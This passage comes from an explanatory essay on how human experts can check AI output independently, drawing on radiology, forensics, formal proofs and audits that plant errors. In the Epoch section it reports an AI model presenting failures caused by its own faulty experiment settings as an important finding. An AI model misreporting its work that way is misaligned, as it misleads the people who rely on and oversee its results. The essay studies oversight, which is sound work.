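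How much expertise a judge needs also depends on which question the debate leaves the judge to decide. Anyone can check whether a quotation appears in an article, but a layperson may do no better than chance at judging whether the researchers in the drug trial had a good reason to exclude 12 patients.

### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, a computer can replace the human judge almost completely. Lean, a language for writing proofs, comes with a program that checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones, regardless of how persuasive the proof is, who wrote it, or whether anyone understands it. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, sometimes when prompted by people with no formal mathematical expertise. If the proof is written in Lean, nobody has to trust such a person to judge the steps.

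Somebody still has to check that the computer proved the right thing. Suppose a hospital wants proof that an infusion pump can never exceed a drug's maximum dose. An engineer writes the limit as an amount per hour, but the doctors meant an amount per day. Even if the proof is flawless, the pump can still give a patient an overdose. Someone who knows about the drug has to catch this mistake, but she only needs to read the statement and its definitions, not the rest of the proof.

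This makes the expert's task much smaller but doesn't remove it. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of the company's AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics. The written proof, which OpenAI had not released, ran to 1,147 pages. Lean can check the steps of such a proof, but physicists must judge whether its definitions describe the physics they care about. Because OpenAI chose these physicists, outsiders might reasonably want others to check the definitions too.

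Many scientific results have no complete formal proof. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tested AI on 82 unresolved questions in mathematics and theoretical physics. The paper warns that its evaluators may share errors, and that their agreement doesn't show how often they accept wrong solutions or reject right ones. It recommends supporting the results with formal proofs, reproduced calculations and fresh literature searches. There may be nothing to reproduce in the rest of a physicist's work. Chandra and colleagues think human experts are still needed to choose worthwhile problems and to notice when an easier one would be just as interesting. They base this on experience and have not measured it.

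### Work that only people have graded well

Epoch AI gives AI models tasks that its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met those standards. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on Epoch's benchmark index, but their results differed when graded by hand.

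*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task in that round if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Even if every number in its report was correct, a researcher had to realise that the numbers reflected the experiment's settings and were little evidence about the models.

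Hand grading has weaknesses too. Epoch chose the tasks, wrote the standards and did the grading, and the earlier round had only 11 tasks. Another organisation might have preferred different work, particularly in graphic design. But any competent researcher, regardless of taste, could confirm the problem with the faulty experiment once somebody had noticed it.

AI graders would be cheaper, but they may be poor at this kind of judgment. *Science and Technology Daily* (2026), a Chinese newspaper, describes a study in which Deborah Talmi of Cambridge University and colleagues had three leading models mark 761 undergraduate essays. The models gave the same degree class as the experts only about half the time. They gave higher marks to longer essays with wider vocabulary and more complex sentences, and tended to mark weak essays too high and strong ones too low. Human markers also disagree with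 one another, so some of the mismatch may not be due to model error. Still, an AI trained to get high marks from such a marker would probably learn to write longer essays before it learned to argue better.

Another approach is to pay a professional to produce a good example. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes the Remote Labor Index, in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's version. That version serves as an answer key, but a project such as an architect's drawing can be done well in more than one way, so the evaluators still have to decide whether a different drawing is as good. If the professional and the evaluators all use the same AI, they may come to regard its usual style as the standard.

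In *TheoPhysEval*, an AI found errors made by physicists, whereas at Epoch, researchers found errors made by AI. The tasks were different, though. The physics problems were calculations with definite answers, while Epoch's tasks left the models to decide what mattered. An expert who lets AI do a calculation can usually compare the result with something else, but if she also lets it decide which findings are important, she may have nothing to compare that decision with.

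People who evaluate oversight methods can test critiques and debates only on questions that somebody can already answer. They then have to judge whether the results will hold for harder questions, and they have no answer key or proof checker for that judgment. If they ask an AI which kinds of failure the tests left out, it may well suggest some they had missed. But if the same AI helped design the tests, it is likely to overlook the same failures again.

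## Which ways of working keep an expert's judgment independent?

A radiologist who has seen an AI's conclusion can't restore her independence by deciding to ignore it. Itiel Dror, a psychologist who studies mistakes in forensic science, thinks people are wrong to believe that they can remove bias by willpower or that experience protects them from it. In *Biased and Biasing* (2025), he recommends controlling what experts see and when.

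### Recording an opinion first

The simplest way to keep a radiologist's judgment independent is to have her read the scan and record her opinion before she sees the software's result. Forensic laboratories have a similar procedure, in which examiners record the features of a crime-scene fingerprint before they look at the suspect's. The FBI took this procedure more seriously after 2004, when its examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. After studying Mayfield's prints, they had gone back to the blurred print from Madrid and thought they saw features in it that were not there.

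Under linear sequential unmasking, an examiner describes the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's. The examiner can make only limited changes to that description later and must document them, according to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*. Dror and others have expanded the procedure to cover other kinds of evidence. In the expanded version, experts examine the evidence itself first, then receive other relevant information, starting with the most objective and least likely to bias them. A radiologist following this order would look at the scan, then read the patient's history, and see the AI's assessment last.

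The order in which an expert sees information may not matter if the later information is powerful enough. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants judged the manner of gunshot deaths, such as suicide or homicide. They adjusted their conclusions from the autopsy to fit the background story, whichever they saw first. An AI with a reputation for being almost always right could have the same effect, though a record of the expert's first conclusion would at least show that she had changed her mind.

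In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested how the timing of AI output affected the judgments of 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output immediately, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional opinion. On the findings that radiologists most often agree about, those who recorded an opinion first rejected 66 percent of the AI's wrong answers and 6 percent of its right ones, compared with 62 percent and 4 percent in the other group. These differences could be due to chance, but across all findings, the group that saw the output immediately agreed with the AI significantly more often.

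Radiologists who recorded an opinion before using the AI didn't clearly take longer. But they changed their minds in only about 5 percent of the cases where they disagreed with the AI, even though the AI alone was more accurate than either group.

Recording an expert's estimate before she sees the AI's shows how much she changes it afterward. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathologists' estimates with and without AI advice. After they saw the advice, their final estimates were on average about halfway between their independent ones and the AI's, whether or not the change made them more accurate. The AI had more influence when they were short of time. If a pathologist thinks 20 percent of the cells in a sample are cancerous and the AI estimates 40, she might report 30. Without a record of her first estimate, readers of the report wouldn't know how far it was from the AI's.

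The AI needs to be independent of the expert too. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 70 doctors, some of whom wrote down their diagnoses before consulting a customised GPT-4, then pasted them into the chat with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently first. Yet in a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when it had not been given them.

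Newer models vary in how much a doctor's input changes their answers. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions and settings of eight models on 61 published cases. When a simulated doctor's list of diagnoses left out the right one, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore record her own opinion, give the AI only the facts of the case in a new conversation, and then compare the two.

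Badly designed software can defeat this procedure by revealing the AI's result too early. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that in a German breast-screening programme, the list of waiting examinations showed which ones the AI had classified as normal. Some radiologists read all the "normal" ones together. Even if they had recorded their opinions before opening the AI's full report, they would have formed those opinions with the AI's help.

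### Making people stop and think

Designers can make people think before they accept an AI's answer without hiding it for long. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried this with 199 people recruited online, who had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

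When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time. Those whom the design forced to slow down and reflect found it 27 percent of the time, and people without AI found it 49 percent of the time on the same questions. Forced reflection therefore recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. It didn't improve accuracy across all the questions, and people tended to like and trust the system less in the conditions where they caught more of its errors.

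*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested similar prompts with 214 people who were reviewing an AI's plan for a piece of writing. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not make the task more tiring, but participants thought a "what if" prompt had helped them more. A hospital that chose prompts by asking its doctors which they preferred might therefore pick the wrong one. Neither experiment tested experts, who may learn to click through a prompt they see many times a day.

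### A second reader who has seen nothing

A second radiologist contributes most if she knows neither the AI's conclusion nor the first radiologist's. Dror compares a series of checks to slices of Swiss cheese. An error gets through only if the holes in every slice line up, which is unlikely unless the people doing one check influence those doing the next.

The main drawback of independence is more disagreement, which somebody has to resolve. When the ScreenTrustCAD trial replaced one of two radiologists with an AI that read the mammograms separately, 38 percent more cases needed a further decision, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. In the same study, second readers who saw a wrong first verdict had about twice the odds of deciding correctly when it came from an AI rather than a radiologist. Their final accuracy was still lower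 with the AI (80.8 percent against 85.0 percent), because the AI raised more false alarms. Readers may be less willing to contradict a colleague than a machine, which is another reason to hide the first radiologist's opinion.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Asking experts how well they check an AI probably won't reveal what share of its errors they catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote code, sometimes with hidden defects. They were often highly confident while missing the defects, and some even misread evidence of a defect. Regulators who require human oversight face the same problem. They could use a checklist to confirm that somebody reviews the AI's output, or test whether the reviewers catch errors. Such testing takes substantial expertise, according to *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*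 (2025).

Airports already run such tests, using software that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage and then shows screeners whether they caught them. At one European airport, screeners caught 88 percent, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* At many airports, screeners who catch too few have to retrain and pass a test before returning to work. But screeners rated about a third of the images as unrealistic in some way. For example, a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Screeners can do well on such images by learning to recognise fakes.

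The Houston Forensic Science Center hides mock cases among its real ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it did so in fields from toxicology to fingerprints. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 mock cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a true match, but they called 40 percent of the comparisons inconclusive, including 74 percent of those involving different guns. The laboratory accepts inconclusive answers and had made some cases difficult on purpose. Still, a radiologist could avoid errors in a similar way by ordering more tests whenever she was unsure, so a hospital that uses mock cases should also count how often its radiologists do this.

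A hospital could measure how often a radiologist catches the AI's errors by mixing old scans with known diagnoses into her work, some of them with a wrong AI verdict. The best wrong verdicts to use would be real ones, from scans where the AI missed a cancer that doctors diagnosed later, because radiologists may find invented errors easier to spot. The hospital would also need to include scans that the AI got right, or the test would reward a radiologist who rejects every AI verdict.

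A reliable estimate takes many planted errors. If a radiologist catches 12 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. If she catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 percent, but planting 100 errors at one a week would take nearly two years. A hospital could get an average for all its radiologists much sooner.

### Practising and testing without AI

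Radiologists who regularly read scans without AI keep practising the search that the software would otherwise do for them. The colonoscopy studies give reason to worry about experts who alternate between working with and without AI, but they don't establish how much practice is enough. Practising on current patients' scans could also deprive those patients of the AI's help. Practising on old scans avoids this, and radiologists can learn immediately what they missed.

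*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares regular tests of forensic examiners to calibrating an instrument. An examiner who fails can't claim to be accurate, but one who passes may still make mistakes in real cases. A radiologist's unaided score is an especially poor guide to how well she works with AI. When they worked alone, the British mammogram readers described earlier were much better at finding the cancers that the AI missed. A hospital therefore has to test its radiologists both with and without AI.

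### Using several models and saving the record

An expert who uses several differently built models can find errors that one model would miss. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30, but all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases they missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A reviewer who uses these systems should therefore spend some of her own time looking for what is missing.

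Litvak did not count false alarms, which are the main drawback of adding models. If five models each wrongly flag 5 percent of healthy scans, and their false alarms are unrelated, about 23 percent of healthy scans will get at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵). A radiologist who has to dismiss that many may start dismissing real warnings too.

Saved prompts and outputs let other people check how an expert and an AI worked together. Keeping the transcripts was the only reason Everett and colleagues discovered that their AI was copying the doctors. They also found that the AI could give different diagnoses for the same case, so nobody can rely on rerunning a prompt to recover a lost answer. A useful record would include the expert's first opinion, the model's version, the prompt, the output, and the reason for any change, each timestamped.

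*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record how much AI helped people review its work and when each defect was found. That would show whether reviewers or users are finding the mistakes. Records take up storage and can expose private information, and they can't show which output changed an expert's mind. The records may also matter in court, where experts increasingly have to disclose their use of AI.

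### When the AI is better

Insisting on unaided judgment can reduce accuracy. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors did about equally well overall whether they or the AI gave an opinion first, but those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. If a doctor makes better decisions after seeing the AI's opinion, her patient may not care how independent those decisions are.

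But an expert who records an opinion need not act on it. Suppose an AI is right about 95 percent of scans, a radiologist working alone is right about 85 percent, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 scans they will disagree about 185 times, and the AI will be right in roughly 143 of those cases, or 77 percent. The radiologist should therefore usually defer to the AI if she knows nothing that it doesn't. Those 185 scans also include about 42 of the AI's 50 errors, so they are the ones to send to another reader. This would help less if she and the AI tended to misread the same scans.

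Lange's exceptions still apply, so she should be more willing to overrule the AI when the case differs from the tested ones or she can point to something specific it missed. If planted errors and follow-up show that her changes usually make the results worse, the hospital should leave that task to the AI and give her work where she adds more. It should then have people read a random sample without AI to notice if the software gets worse. The radiology report should also say that no radiologist checked the scan, so that patients don't mistake a signature for a second opinion.

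### Three questions for the radiologist

In the opening example, the radiologist told the patient that the scan was clear after the AI had marked it clear. Suppose the patient had worrying symptoms and belongs to the group described earlier, in which 300 out of 1,000 people have cancer. The AI marks 695 of their scans as clear, and 30 of those 695 people have cancer. Based on the AI's result alone, the patient therefore has a 4.3 percent chance of having cancer.

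First, the patient asks whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's verdict. Suppose she catches cancers the AI missed as often as the British mammogram readers did, and wrongly rejects 3 percent of correct "clear" verdicts whichever she saw first. If she saw the AI's verdict first, she catches 39 percent of the 30 missed cancers, and her agreement with a "clear" verdict lowers the patient's chance of cancer to 2.8 percent. If she recorded her own opinion first and stood by it, she catches 71 percent, and her agreement lowers the chance to 1.3 percent.

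Next, the patient asks how often the radiologist rejects the AI's wrong verdicts. If the hospital has measured this by planting errors, the patient can use that rate instead of a guess based on other radiologists. The chance is 4.0 percent if the radiologist catches only 10 percent of the errors and 0.9 percent if she catches 80 percent, even if she saw the AI's verdict first. Once the patient knows the radiologist's catch rate under her usual working conditions, knowing whether she saw the verdict first adds little, because it was useful only for estimating that rate.

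Finally, the patient asks whether the second reader saw the same AI output. Suppose the first radiologist saw it and catches 39 percent of the cancers the AI misses. A second reader who also saw it and catches the same share lowers the chance of cancer from 2.8 to 1.8 percent. A second reader who saw neither the AI's output nor the first radiologist's verdict, and catches 71 percent, lowers it to 0.8 percent.

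| What the patient learns | Missed cancers still called clear | Healthy people still called clear | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI's verdict | 30 | 665 | 4.3% |
| Radiologist saw the AI's verdict first | 18 | 645 | 2.8% |
| Radiologist recorded her opinion first | 9 | 645 | 1.3% |
| Tests show she catches 10% of missed cancers | 27 | 645 | 4.0% |
| Tests show she catches 80% of missed cancers | 6 | 645 | 0.9% |
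| Both readers saw the AI's verdict | 11 | 626 | 1.8% |
| First reader saw it, second saw neither verdict | 5 | 626 | 0.8% |

The figures for two readers assume that they miss different cancers. If six of the 30 were invisible to everyone, a second reader who saw neither verdict would lower the chance only to about 1.2 percent. The answers also matter much less to someone without symptoms at a routine screening, because the AI's verdict alone leaves them a chance of only about 0.1 percent. A patient with symptoms who learns that both readers saw the AI's verdict has good reason to ask for a third reader who hasn't seen it.
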